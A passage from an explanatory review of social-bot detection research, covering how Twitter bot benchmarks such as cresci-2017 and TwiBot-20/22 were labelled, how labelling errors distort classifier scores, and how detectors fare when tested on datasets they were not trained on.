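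Other teams had students label the accounts or did it themselves. Students labelled gilani-2017, and two postgraduates who knew Twitter well labelled the spam bots in *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which include two of the groups in cresci-2017. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues labelled such groups by first collecting suspects, such as every account that had retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome, and then comparing each account's posts with those of all the others. They labelled as bots 991 of the candidate's retweeters (about half), 94.5% of the accounts that had tweeted an app's hashtag, and 89% of those that had tweeted suspicious Amazon links.

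One candidate's bots looked human when viewed individually, with stolen photos, invented biographies, thousands of followers and a few ordinary tweets a day. But they all retweeted the candidate within minutes of each new post, which exposed them. Comparing accounts can therefore reveal bots that a profile check would miss, but it can't find a bot that works alone, and it may mislabel a few real supporters who retweet quickly.

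### Crowdworkers

Paid crowdworkers can label far more accounts than a research team can. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* describes crowdsourcing as slow, expensive and prone to error, but still useful for building labelled datasets. Cost need not be the main obstacle, since Cresci and his team paid 410 dollars for 13,284 judgements when they tested crowdworkers on accounts the team had already labelled.

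The researchers recruited 247 people from 42 countries through CrowdFlower. They kept only workers who got more than 70% of a set of test questions right. Three workers labelled each of 4,428 accounts "spambot", "genuine" or "unable to classify", and the majority label was final. The table gives the results for the 4,286 accounts that were still visible at the end.

| Type of account | Accounts | Majority answer correct | Fleiss' kappa |
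|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spam bots | 1,516 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Spam bots posing as ordinary people | 1,393 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 92% | 0.410 |

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, can be near zero even when workers often agree. Cresci and his team therefore misread the value near zero for simple spam bots as a sign that workers rarely agreed about them. If each worker independently recognised 82% of these bots, a majority of three would be right on 91% of them, and any two workers would agree on 70% (0.82² + 0.18²). Two people who each answer "spambot" 82% of the time would also agree on 70% by chance, so kappa would be zero. When every account in a group has the same true label, kappa measures only whether some accounts are consistently harder to label than others.

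The workers' main error was missing bots. A dataset built from their majority answers would have had 2,463 accounts labelled human, of which 1,196, or 49%, would have been bots. Only 110 genuine accounts would have been mislabelled as bots. These figures assume that the researchers' own labels are right, and the workers had a harder task because they judged accounts one by one. But most labelled datasets come from people who look at one account at a time.

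The test questions gave no warning of this failure, because they used accounts that were easy to recognise. TwiBot-20 had a similar safeguard. To label it, Feng and colleagues hired workers through the company Appen, all of them active Twitter users, and gave them a guide to five signs of a bot:

- tweets that lack relevance or originality
- highly automated activity
- links to phishing or commercials
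- repeated identical tweets
- irrelevant links

For TwiBot-20, five workers judged each account and could answer "undecided". Feng and colleagues mixed in accounts that were clearly bots or clearly human, and used only the answers of workers who got more than 80% of these right. They labelled every verified account human, whatever the votes. For the rest, they accepted any answer that four of the five workers gave. When the workers were more divided, Feng and colleagues sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged the reply. They then examined the remaining accounts themselves and discarded those on which they could not agree. The workers made 63,816 judgements, enough for five on each of about 12,760 accounts, but the finished dataset has 11,826 labelled accounts, so Feng and colleagues seem to have dropped about 900, or 7%. The dropped accounts would have been the hardest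 cases, so scores on TwiBot-20 are probably a little higher than they would be if these had been kept.

If workers made mistakes independently and were each right 80% of the time, about 99% of the labels set by the four-out-of-five rule would be right. Four or more workers would vote correctly on 73.7% of accounts and wrongly on only 0.7%. The CrowdFlower experiment suggests that mistakes are not independent. A bot with a convincing profile misleads most of the people who look at it, so adding more voters does not help.

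Feng and colleagues checked their labels against earlier descriptions of bots. As expected, most accounts labelled as bots had fewer followers than accounts they followed, and their usernames looked slightly more random than those of humans. Unexpectedly, they had tweeted less than humans, which Feng and colleagues attributed to bots having evolved. The check is weak support for the labels, because a mismatch would not have counted against them and a match could mean that the workers who labelled the accounts shared the same expectations. Twitter warned in a blog post against assuming that an account with a strange name must be a bot.

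### Raters who take opponents for bots

Politics is another source of shared mistakes. In *Disagree?* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were humans or social bots. Participants more familiar with Twitter tended to suspect accounts with opposing political views, but participants as a whole did not. The researchers suggested that experienced users may call an account a "social bot" as an insult. According to Wischnewski's university, Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants who used bot-detection software mostly did so to confirm an opinion they had already formed. Showing labellers a bot score may therefore do little to correct this bias.

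In her doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media*, Wischnewski (2021) sums up this study and a later one as finding that users see accounts they agree with as more human-like and accounts they disagree with as more bot-like. This is broader than the first study's result, which found the effect only in a subgroup.

*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 656 participants in which Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. A newer paper, *Not our kind of crowd!*, includes a survey of 452 users of X (formerly Twitter) and also concludes that partisanship distorts Americans' ideas of bots and their ability to identify them.

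The people in these experiments did not annotate any benchmark, so the results don't show how many benchmark labels politics has affected. They do show a risk for datasets of political accounts, such as midterm-18. A panel of Democrats could label a conservative human as a bot despite the evidence, and a panel of Republicans could label a conservative bot as human. In either case, the panel's high agreement would make the wrong label look reliable.

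### Replies and suspensions

Some labels don't depend on anyone's impression of a profile. For cresci-2017, researchers labelled accounts as human based on their answers to a question. They discarded the accounts that did not reply, so the dataset over-represents people willing to answer a stranger. A reply doesn't rule out a cyborg, and it is weaker evidence today because a language model can answer a simple question fluently.

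Researchers can also label accounts by waiting to see which ones the platform suspends. After several years, Cresci and his team checked what had happened to the accounts in their study. Twitter had suspended 99% of a group of bots that posted scam links and 73.5% of the fake followers the team had bought. But it had suspended only 4.6% of the mayoral candidate's bots, 3.8% of those promoting the app and none of those advertising Amazon products. Someone who labelled suspended accounts as bots and all others as humans would have mislabelled nearly all the accounts in these last three groups.

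The rule worked well on the genuine accounts, since Twitter had suspended only 6 of the 3,474. However, these accounts belonged to people who had answered a researcher's question. Twitter also suspends humans who break its rules, so suspension is better evidence of misbehaviour than of automation.

### How TwiBot-22 got its labels

TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, too many for people to label, so Feng and colleagues trained models on a small set of human judgements and used those models to label the rest. Their method has six steps.

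1. They picked 1,000 accounts at random and gave each to five experts, who answered "human", "bot" or "not sure". The majority decided. The experts were 17 researchers from their own group who used Twitter and had worked with TwiBot-20. Feng and colleagues set 800 of these accounts aside for training and 200 for testing.
2. They wrote eight labelling rules by hand. Some look for spam keywords in tweets and profile descriptions, and others use profile details such as the verified badge.
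3. They trained seven models on the 800 accounts. Three of them (a random forest, a similar method called AdaBoost and a small neural network) use profile features such as creation date, follower count and name length. The other four are neural networks that use a fuller description of the account, and three of these, known as GCN, GAT and R-GCN, also use its links to other accounts.
4. For each model, they calculated how uncertain each prediction was and threw away the 40% that were least certain. If a model gives an account the probability *h* of being human and *b* of being a bot, its uncertainty is −(*h* log *h* + *b* log *b*). This is greatest (0.69, using natural logarithms) when both are 0.5, and it falls to 0.33 when one of them is 0.9.
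5. They fed the rules' answers and the remaining predictions into Snorkel, a program that combines unreliable labels. It estimates how far to trust each source, largely from how often the sources agree with one another, and gives each account a probability of being a bot.
6. They trained a last small neural network on these probabilities, and its answers became the dataset's labels.

The final labels matched the experts' majority label on 181 of the 200 test accounts (90.5%). With so few accounts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

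The 90.5% agreement should also be compared with the result of labelling every account human. Bots make up 14% of TwiBot-22. If the same was true of the 200 test accounts, about 28 were bots, and labelling every account human would have matched the experts on 86%. The dataset's labels disagreed with the experts on 19 accounts. If half of these were humans labelled as bots and half were bots labelled as human, about a third of the bot labels would be wrong, compared with about one in eighteen of the human labels. The actual split may be different, but an overall agreement of 90.5% is compatible with quite unreliable bot labels.

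### Labels that may favour similar models

Models produced most of TwiBot-22's labels, so a classifier that resembles those models might reproduce the labels more easily, including the wrong ones. The published scores allow a rough check, because Feng and colleagues tested six graph neural networks on both TwiBot-22 and TwiBot-20, where the labels came mainly from people. Three of the six are the same types of network as those that helped label TwiBot-22. BotRGCN is an R-GCN, and the labelling networks used the BotRGCN paper's method of describing accounts.

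| Graph neural network | Same kind helped to label TwiBot-22 | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | yes | 85.7 | 79.7 |
| GAT | yes | 83.3 | 79.5 |
| GCN | yes | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| SimpleHGN | no | 86.7 | 76.7 |
| RGT | no | 86.6 | 76.5 |
| HGT | no | 86.9 | 74.9 |

On TwiBot-20, the three networks with no counterpart among the labellers all score higher than the three that have one. On TwiBot-22 the order is reversed, and the three with counterparts take the top three places among all the methods. SimpleHGN and HGT start from the same account features as BotRGCN, so a difference in inputs doesn't explain why they rank lower on TwiBot-22.

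The idea that the labels caused the reversal is an inference, and there is evidence against it. A random forest and AdaBoost also helped label the accounts, yet methods built on them gained no visible advantage. SGBot, a random forest, scored 75.1%, and a detector that uses AdaBoost scored 71.3%. The simpler networks may also cope better with a graph of a million accounts, or with a training set that contains few bots. Ranking the methods on the expert-labelled accounts alone would be a fairer test. Even if the labels favour models similar to those that helped produce them, this can't be the only reason that graph neural networks do well, since they also lead on TwiBot-20.

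The labels in cresci-2017 may give a similar advantage to a different kind of detector. The researchers found the mayoral candidate's bots by comparing the accounts' behaviour. Their detector writes each account's actions as a string of characters and flags accounts whose strings share an unusually long stretch. On a test set of these bots and an equal number of humans, it was 97.6% accurate, while Botometer, which judges accounts one at a time, was 73.4% accurate. Bots that did not resemble one another could not have been labelled as bots in the test set, so the test was bound to suit a detector that looks for similar accounts. The detector may well deserve its score, though, since the bots did act together.

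### What the Bot Repository's labels mean

A label can also be right under one definition and wrong under another. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil (2022) criticise the Bot Repository datasets used to train Botometer. They define a social bot narrowly, as an automated account that poses as a person and that malicious operators use to manipulate opinion. They argue that many of the Repository's "bots" are not even automated.

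Their clearest example is the "content polluters" of caverlee-2011, which they describe as the largest group of bots in Botometer's training data. They point out that the collectors did not claim these accounts were automated. But Varol and colleagues, who reused about 15,000 of the accounts as training data, describe them as "manually verified Twitter bots".

Gallwitz and Kreil also found accounts labelled as bots because they appeared to take part in "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. This organised following looks artificial, but people can do it by hand.

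They have a third complaint, about the people who did the labelling. Many, they write, were apparently laypeople who relied on doubtful clues, such as a missing profile picture, digits in the username or a large number of retweets. They explain the problem with Bayes' rule. The best decision is to call an account a bot when

*p*(bot) × *p*(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(*x* | human),

where *x* is what the labeller sees and *p*(bot) is the share of accounts that are bots. A labeller can get each of the three quantities wrong, by believing that bots are more common than they are, by misjudging what bots look like and by having too narrow an idea of how people behave on Twitter.

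Misjudging how common bots are can have a large effect. Suppose a certain kind of profile is four times as common among bots as among humans. A labeller who believes that half of all accounts are bots will put the chance that such an account is a bot at 80%. If the true share is 15%, the chance is about 41%, and "human" is the better label.

The complaint about caverlee-2011 is well founded because it rests on the collectors' own term. The claim about laypeople is harder to apply to every dataset. Varol and colleagues did work without precise instructions, but the spam bots in cresci-2017 came from researchers who compared whole groups of accounts. In the CrowdFlower experiment, ordinary workers mislabelled only 8% of genuine accounts as bots, and they made this mistake far less often than they missed bots.

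Cresci and colleagues, in their paper on misconceptions in bot research, reply that Gallwitz and Kreil were themselves inconsistent when they checked accounts by hand. They say the two published no labelling guide, left suspended accounts out of some analyses but counted them as human in others, and counted accounts that repost through software as human. Gallwitz and Kreil had written that the exact definition did not matter for their purposes because most of the accounts they examined showed no automation. That is reasonable for accounts with no trace of software, but for news feeds and cyborgs the label depends entirely on the definition.

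Benchmarks also differ in how they label harmless bots. Feng and colleagues define the TwiBot-20 task as finding bots with malicious goals, though they asked workers whether a bot operated the account. The workers' guide lists five signs of a bot, two of which are irrelevant links and phishing or commercial links. A bot that posts art once a day shows few of the signs, so a worker could reasonably have called it human, but the same account would be labelled a bot in the botwiki dataset.

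According to Twitter's blog post, the company's reviewers decide whether an account is automated, a real person paid to behave like a bot, or a real person who just resembles one. A dataset with only two labels has to class the paid person as either a bot or a human.

### How wrong labels change a score

A short formula gives the effect of random mistakes in the labels. Let *a* be the share of labels that are right and *c* the classifier's true accuracy. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

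*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

If 90.5% of the labels are correct, a perfect classifier scores 90.5%, and one that is truly 95% accurate scores about 86.4% (0.905 × 0.95 + 0.095 × 0.05). Differences between classifiers also shrink by about a fifth, because each point of true accuracy adds only 2 × 0.905 − 1 = 0.81 points to the score.

When a classifier repeats a mistake in the labels, the test counts its answer as correct, which raises its score. If *a* is the share of labels that are right and *s* is the share of wrong labels that the classifier repeats, its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by (1 − *a*)(2*s* − 1). This is positive whenever the classifier repeats more than half of the wrong labels. The table shows four classifiers tested against labels that are 90.5% right.

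| Classifier's errors on correctly labelled accounts | Wrong labels repeated | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 95.0% | 86.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 86.0% | 95.5% |

The least accurate classifier has the highest score, 5 points above what a perfect classifier would get. It could score that high by learning a habit of the labellers, such as treating usernames with many digits as a sign of a bot.

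The figures from varol-icwsm are hard to interpret for the same reason. Botometer agreed with the annotators on 79% of accounts, more often than the annotators agreed with one another. If all the mistakes were independent, the formula would put Botometer's accuracy at about 91% and each annotator's at about 85%. But the annotators looked for flags such as a stock profile image, and Botometer has a feature for the default picture. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared mistakes, and the amount can't be calculated from these figures.

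Feng and colleagues compare the 90.5% agreement of TwiBot-22's labels with what they call the "80% accuracy standard" of TwiBot-20. If this meant that 80% of TwiBot-20's labels were right, and if the mistakes were random, then under the formula no classifier could be expected to score more than 80%. HGT scores 86.9%, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

The 80% is the score workers had to beat on the test questions. It applies to individual workers judging easy accounts, before any voting, so the final labels could be more or less than 80% accurate. HGT's score means that more than 80% of the labels are right or that HGT repeats some of the mistakes, and probably both. A separate study gives a better comparison. Feng and colleagues asked six researchers to judge 500 accounts from each dataset, with three researchers per account. The researchers agreed with TwiBot-22's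 labels more often than with TwiBot-20's.

### Better labels

Cresci and colleagues recommend that several annotators work independently from a shared, published guide with one consistent definition of a bot, preferably based on something objective, such as the use of automation. Such a guide should cover known hard cases, including cyborgs, news feeds, accounts that repost through an app, members of follow trains and people paid to post. It could also have annotators record separately whether software does the posting, whether the account poses as a person and whether it does harm. Researchers with different definitions could then derive their own labels from the same answers.

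Independent raters are useful only if they make different mistakes. Five researchers from one group, or five workers with the same politics, may all be wrong together. For political accounts, a panel should include people from both sides. Test questions should include difficult accounts that the researchers know to be bots or humans from other evidence, such as bots they bought. The test questions in the CrowdFlower experiment were easy, and workers who passed them missed three-quarters of the convincing bots. If the bots may belong to a group, raters should also see the accounts side by side.

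*Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) presents a browser extension that adds a labelling form to the pages of X, Bluesky, Instagram and nine other platforms, so that annotators judge accounts where they would normally see them. Researchers can design the questions without writing code. They can also replace the text of posts or the numbers on a profile before the annotator sees them, which would let them measure how much a follower count or a political opinion affects the label. Najafi and colleagues tested whether the extension keeps working when websites change their layout, but not whether it produces better bot labels.

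An "unsure" option is already common, but research teams often delete the accounts labelled that way. This removes the hardest accounts from the test and makes every classifier look better than it would on a live platform. Scoring these accounts as a separate third group would avoid the problem. A separate class for cyborgs is also practical. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* describes a 2016 study by Wang and colleagues in which ten trained volunteers sorted accounts into humans, cyborgs and Sybils, which are fake accounts controlled by one person.

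Cresci and colleagues would replace the two labels with a continuous score for how automated an account is. Annotators who disagree on the label may also disagree on the score, but a score doesn't force a partly automated account into one class. A simpler graded label is the share of raters who answered "bot". If datasets included every rater's vote, researchers could report a classifier's accuracy separately for accounts on which raters agreed and accounts on which they didn't, and so check whether its mistakes fall on the accounts that people also found hard.

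## Testing a classifier on datasets it has not seen

Artefacts and labelling habits that raise a classifier's score on one dataset don't help it with accounts that another team gathered and labelled. Researchers measure how much the score drops with cross-dataset tests, training the classifier on one or more datasets and testing it on another.

### Four test designs

| Design | Training accounts | Test accounts | What differs between them |
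|---|---|---|---|
| Within-dataset split | Most of one dataset | The rest of the same dataset | Only the individual accounts |
| Train on one, test on another | One dataset | Another dataset | Bots, humans, labelling and share of bots |
| Leave one dataset out | Every dataset but one | The remaining dataset | The same four things, but the training data are more varied |
| Leave one bot class out | Humans and every class of bot but one | The remaining class of bot | Only the bots |

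A within-dataset test measures how well the features reproduce one team's labels. Pooling many datasets and splitting the pool at random is still a within-dataset test, because every dataset ends up in both the training and test data. Botometer's AUC of 0.99 on its 14 datasets comes from a test of this kind.

Training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another changes nearly everything at once, and a low score may mean only that the training data were narrow. That explanation is less likely when researchers train on every dataset except the one they test on. This design is also the closest to running a finished tool on new accounts. Leaving one class of bots, such as a single botnet, out of the training data is a more controlled experiment, because the humans don't change and so can't explain a drop in the score.

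### Every dataset against every other

Yang and colleagues trained a random forest with SGBot's 20 profile features on each of 11 datasets and tested it on the other ten. Some sources contained only bots or only humans, so they combined these with other sources. Botwiki-verified combines the botwiki bots with half of the verified accounts, and vendor-verified combines purchased fake followers with the other half. Political-feedback adds 62 political bots to botometer-feedback-2019.

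The table gives the AUCs for seven of the datasets and averages calculated from them. The AUCs appear in *Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022), a comparison of detectors that labels them "Botometer", although they come from the forest with 20 profile features.

| Trained on | botwiki-verified | vendor-verified | cresci-2017 | gilani-2017 | political-feedback | cresci-rtbust-2019 | cresci-stock-2018 | Average |
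|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki-verified | – | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| vendor-verified | 1.00 | – | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| political-feedback | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.73 | – | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.60 | – | 0.70 | 0.73 |
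| cresci-stock-2018 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | |

No dataset produced a classifier that worked well on all the others. The forest trained on gilani-2017 scored 0.45 on two datasets, so it tended to rank humans above bots. One of them, cresci-stock-2018, has 13,000 accounts, so a score that far below 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

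Yang and colleagues call the average of a column the dataset's separability, meaning how easily classifiers trained elsewhere can tell its bots from its humans. They call the average of a row its generalizability, meaning how well a classifier trained on it does elsewhere. Across their 11 datasets, the two were only weakly correlated, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.6). With so few datasets, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Still, the result gives no good reason to assume that a dataset with easily recognised bots is good training material.

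In the seven-dataset table, average scores range from 0.59 to 0.97 across test datasets (columns), but only from 0.69 to 0.77 across training datasets (rows). The choice of test dataset therefore matters much more than the choice of training dataset, and one good cross-dataset score may only mean that the test dataset was easy. Every classifier in the table scores at least 0.94 on botwiki-verified, where the humans are prominent people with large followings. The scores of 0.99 and 1.00 between botwiki-verified and vendor-verified are even weaker evidence of generalization, because the humans in both datasets come from the same collection of verified accounts.

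### Leaving one dataset out

Hays and colleagues ran both kinds of cross-dataset test in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained random forests on four features that nearly all their datasets share: an account's numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets, and user-made lists that include it. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, most balanced accuracies were close to 50%, and some were well below.

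They then trained on all but one of the datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy on held-out accounts from the training datasets and on the dataset they left out.

| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| midterm-18 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
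| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| botometer-feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

On six of the ten datasets, the forest did at most 7 points better than giving every account the same label. On gilani-2017, it found only about one bot in seven, judging by its accuracy and F1.

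Shared accounts explain much of the success on cresci-2015 and cresci-2017. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are also in cresci-2017, so leaving out cresci-2015 did not remove its bots from the training data. Cresci-2017 also contains the 1,000 bots of yang-2013, so when Hays and colleagues left out cresci-2017, about 40% of its bots stayed in the training data as part of cresci-2015 and yang-2013.

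Midterm-18 shares no bots with the two Cresci datasets. Hays and colleagues suggest that one research group collected all three by similar methods, but midterm-18 comes from Yang's group in Indiana and the other two come from Cresci's. A simpler explanation is that midterm-18 is easy enough to classify using a decision tree with only one question.

On yang-2013, the forest had an accuracy of 32% and a balanced accuracy of 62%, which together imply that it found nearly all of the bots but also flagged about three-quarters of the humans. It had already trained on those bots, which are also in cresci-2017, but not on the humans. Bots also made up about two-thirds of the training accounts but 9% of yang-2013, and a forest trained mostly on bots readily labels accounts as bots.

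### Leaving one kind of bot out

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, tested how a classifier handles a kind of bot it has never met. The name stands for "leave one botnet out". They assembled more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, including:

- 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels
- 500,000 "bursty" bots that posted a few links to blacklisted sites straight after their creation and then fell silent
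- 700,000 accounts flagged by DeBot, a service that looks for matching tweet times
- purchased fake followers and the spam bots of cresci-2017
- bots that had attacked the journalists Brian Krebs and Ben Nimmo

They assumed that real people rarely follow bots, so they collected human accounts by starting from one real user, adding the accounts that user followed, and repeating this for up to four steps. This gave them more than a million English-speaking accounts.

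They described each account with 30 features from its profile and tweets. Their best model was 97.8% accurate in a pooled test with no class larger than 30,000 bots and as many humans as bots. It was 93.9% accurate when they drew 500 bots from each of the larger classes so that no class dominated. They then removed one class at a time from the training data, retrained the model and tested it on the missing class, repeating this 100 times per class with fresh samples. The model caught 57.5% of the bots in the missing class on average, ranging from 98% for the bursty bots to under 1% for one group of spam bots from cresci-2017.

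Echeverría and colleagues compare the 57.5% with 94.3% for a model trained on all the classes. The 94.3% seems to include the humans in the test, because it hardly varies between classes. A follow-up experiment gives a fairer comparison. In it, they put a few bots from the missing class back into the training data. The table shows the percentage of the remaining bots that the model caught, for seven of the classes and the average of all 13.

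| Class left out | None put back | 8 put back | 32 put back | 256 put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Attack on Ben Nimmo | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bots caught with honeypots | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Star Wars bots | 59.4 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Spam bots advertising jobs | 4.0 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Spam bots posting scam links | 1.7 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
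| One group of spam bots posing as people | 0.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Average of 13 classes | 58.5 | 75.4 | 83.4 | 91.7 |

On this comparison, the model loses about 33 points when it has no examples of a class. The average result is better than Echeverría and colleagues suggest when they describe it as almost as bad as random. A coin toss would catch half of the bots but also flag half of the humans, whereas the model's pooled accuracy of 93.9% implies that it flagged at most about 12% of humans. The average describes few of the unseen classes, because the model recognised some well and missed others almost completely.

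The average probably overstates the model's performance, because two of the 13 classes seem to overlap. One has 721 fake followers, exactly the combined size of three smaller classes of accounts bought from different vendors (33 + 64 + 624), and the largest of those three is also among the 13. If they do overlap, holding out either class would still leave many of its accounts in the training data. Without these two classes, the average falls from 57.5% to about 52%.

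Which bots a classifier misses depends on its training data. Echeverría and colleagues also ran Botometer on up to 1,000 accounts from each class. Botometer gave a score above 0.5 to 99% of the spam bots posing as people that their own model had missed, but to only 3% of the bursty bots, which their own model had caught without training on them.

### Communities within one dataset

Testing a classifier on a different dataset changes both the accounts and how they were labelled. Feng and colleagues kept the labelling the same by taking ten communities from one dataset, TwiBot-22. Five were groups of closely connected accounts around @BarackObama, @elonmusk, @CNN, @NeurIPSConf and @ladygaga, and the other five were made up of people who used similar hashtags. The researchers trained classifiers on one community and tested them on another.

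BotRGCN had the best average accuracy over all the pairs, 3.66 points ahead of RGT. But classifiers that scored well within a dataset did not always score well across communities. GAT, for example, beat the feature-based classifier from *LOBO* by 5.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 3.8 on TwiBot-22, but was 2.55 points behind it across communities.

Feng and colleagues conclude that graph-based methods generalise better, though GAT's result is an exception. Their evidence comes from one dataset, whose labels came partly from networks of the same type as BotRGCN. Some accounts may belong to two communities, since a follower of Elon Musk can use the same hashtags as people in another group. The test is easier than a cross-dataset test because the accounts come from the same months and labelling process.

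Two papers from 2025 use the same design to test transfer between communities. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* splits MGTAB, another labelled dataset, into ten communities and finds that graph detectors trained only on labels transfer poorly, while those that first learn from the network without labels do better. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* reports better transfer when the training data also include material from artificial bots that learned to evade the detector.

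### Tests on newer bots

Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023. Fox-2023 is a dataset of malicious bots that use large language models to write their posts. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans. Answering at random gives a macro-F1 of 40% to 50% unless one class is very rare.

| Method | Macro-F1 on TwiBot-20 | Macro-F1 on Fox-2023 |
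|---|---|---|
| Random forest on profile features | 60.4 | 23.4 |
| AdaBoost on profile features | 68.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa, a language model, on posts | 48.9 | 79.9 |
| MGDIL, their own method | 76.7 | 94.1 |

The profile-based classifiers did much worse than guessing on the newer bots, and the text-based one did no better than guessing on TwiBot-20. MGDIL was the only method in the table that did well on both. It fine-tunes a language model on profile descriptions and summaries of posts.

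That is better than earlier cross-dataset results, but neither test is strong. A rule that checks only for the verified badge is 82% accurate on TwiBot-20, slightly above MGDIL's 79.8%. The training data included collections of celebrities and verified users, so MGDIL could have learned to treat the badge as a sign of a human. Its success on TwiBot-20 would then come partly from an artefact the datasets share. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) warns that models that do well on Fox-2023 may struggle against the more advanced bots on today's platforms.

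Language models given only instructions, with no training on labelled accounts, did poorly on TwiBot-20. Qiao and colleagues measured 57.4% accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47.5% for GPT-5.4-nano, while always answering "bot" scores about 56%. La Gatta et al. (2026), *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, measured 51% for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% when they showed it four labelled examples. In their main experiment, they trained other detectors on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011 and applied them to influence campaigns that were not in the training data, as a platform would have to.

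A single cross-dataset run can mislead, because two teams could train the same model on the same accounts and reach opposite conclusions about whether it transfers. Qiao and colleagues trained graph neural networks on cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-20, repeating each experiment with five random starting points. The accuracy of one of the networks, GCN, averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

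### How a classifier can do worse than guessing

Suppose a classifier uses one feature, the number of posts per day, and learns from four bots and four humans.

| | Bots' posts per day | Humans' posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 60, 45, 30, 18 | 10, 8, 4, 2 |
| Test dataset | 20, 5, 2, 1 | 40, 25, 12, 3 |

In the training dataset, the bots post more than the humans, so the classifier learns to label an account a bot if it posts more than 14 times a day. This rule is correct for all eight training accounts. In the test dataset, the bots could be fake followers, which have little reason to post, and the humans could be enthusiasts who post often. The rule flags one bot and two humans in this dataset, so it labels only three of the eight accounts correctly (37.5%).

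The AUC shows the reversal more clearly. The test dataset has 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of one bot and one human, and the bot posted more in only three of them. The bot with 20 posts outranks the humans with 12 and 3, and the bot with 5 outranks the human with 3, so the AUC is 3/16, or 0.19. A classifier that treated inactivity as the sign of a bot would score 13/16, or 0.81. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the feature separates bots from humans in the new dataset, but in the opposite direction.

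Hays and colleagues offer this kind of reversal as a possible reason for their scores below 50%. This fits other researchers' finding that the bots in TwiBot-20 had tweeted less than the humans. Torusdağ and colleagues report a more extreme case. They trained a detector designed by Kudugunta and Ferrara on ten datasets made up largely of spammers, fake followers and ordinary users. Its AUC was 0.25 on a mixture of botwiki's declared bots and the accounts in botometer-feedback-2019. Many of the humans in botometer-feedback-2019 are hard to classify and may look like bots.

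An AUC close to 0.5 can mean that the classifier learned nothing useful, or that its rule works for some of the new bots and is backwards for others.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A classifier can fail on a new dataset for several reasons, each of which has its own check: the share of bots may have changed, it may use too few features, the accounts may be different, or the labels may follow a different definition of a bot.

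The share of bots is the easiest explanation to test because it affects accuracy and precision but not AUC. If AUC holds up on the new dataset while accuracy falls, the classifier still ranks accounts well, and a different threshold may be enough to restore accuracy. Bot share can't explain the AUC of 0.45 that Yang and colleagues found.

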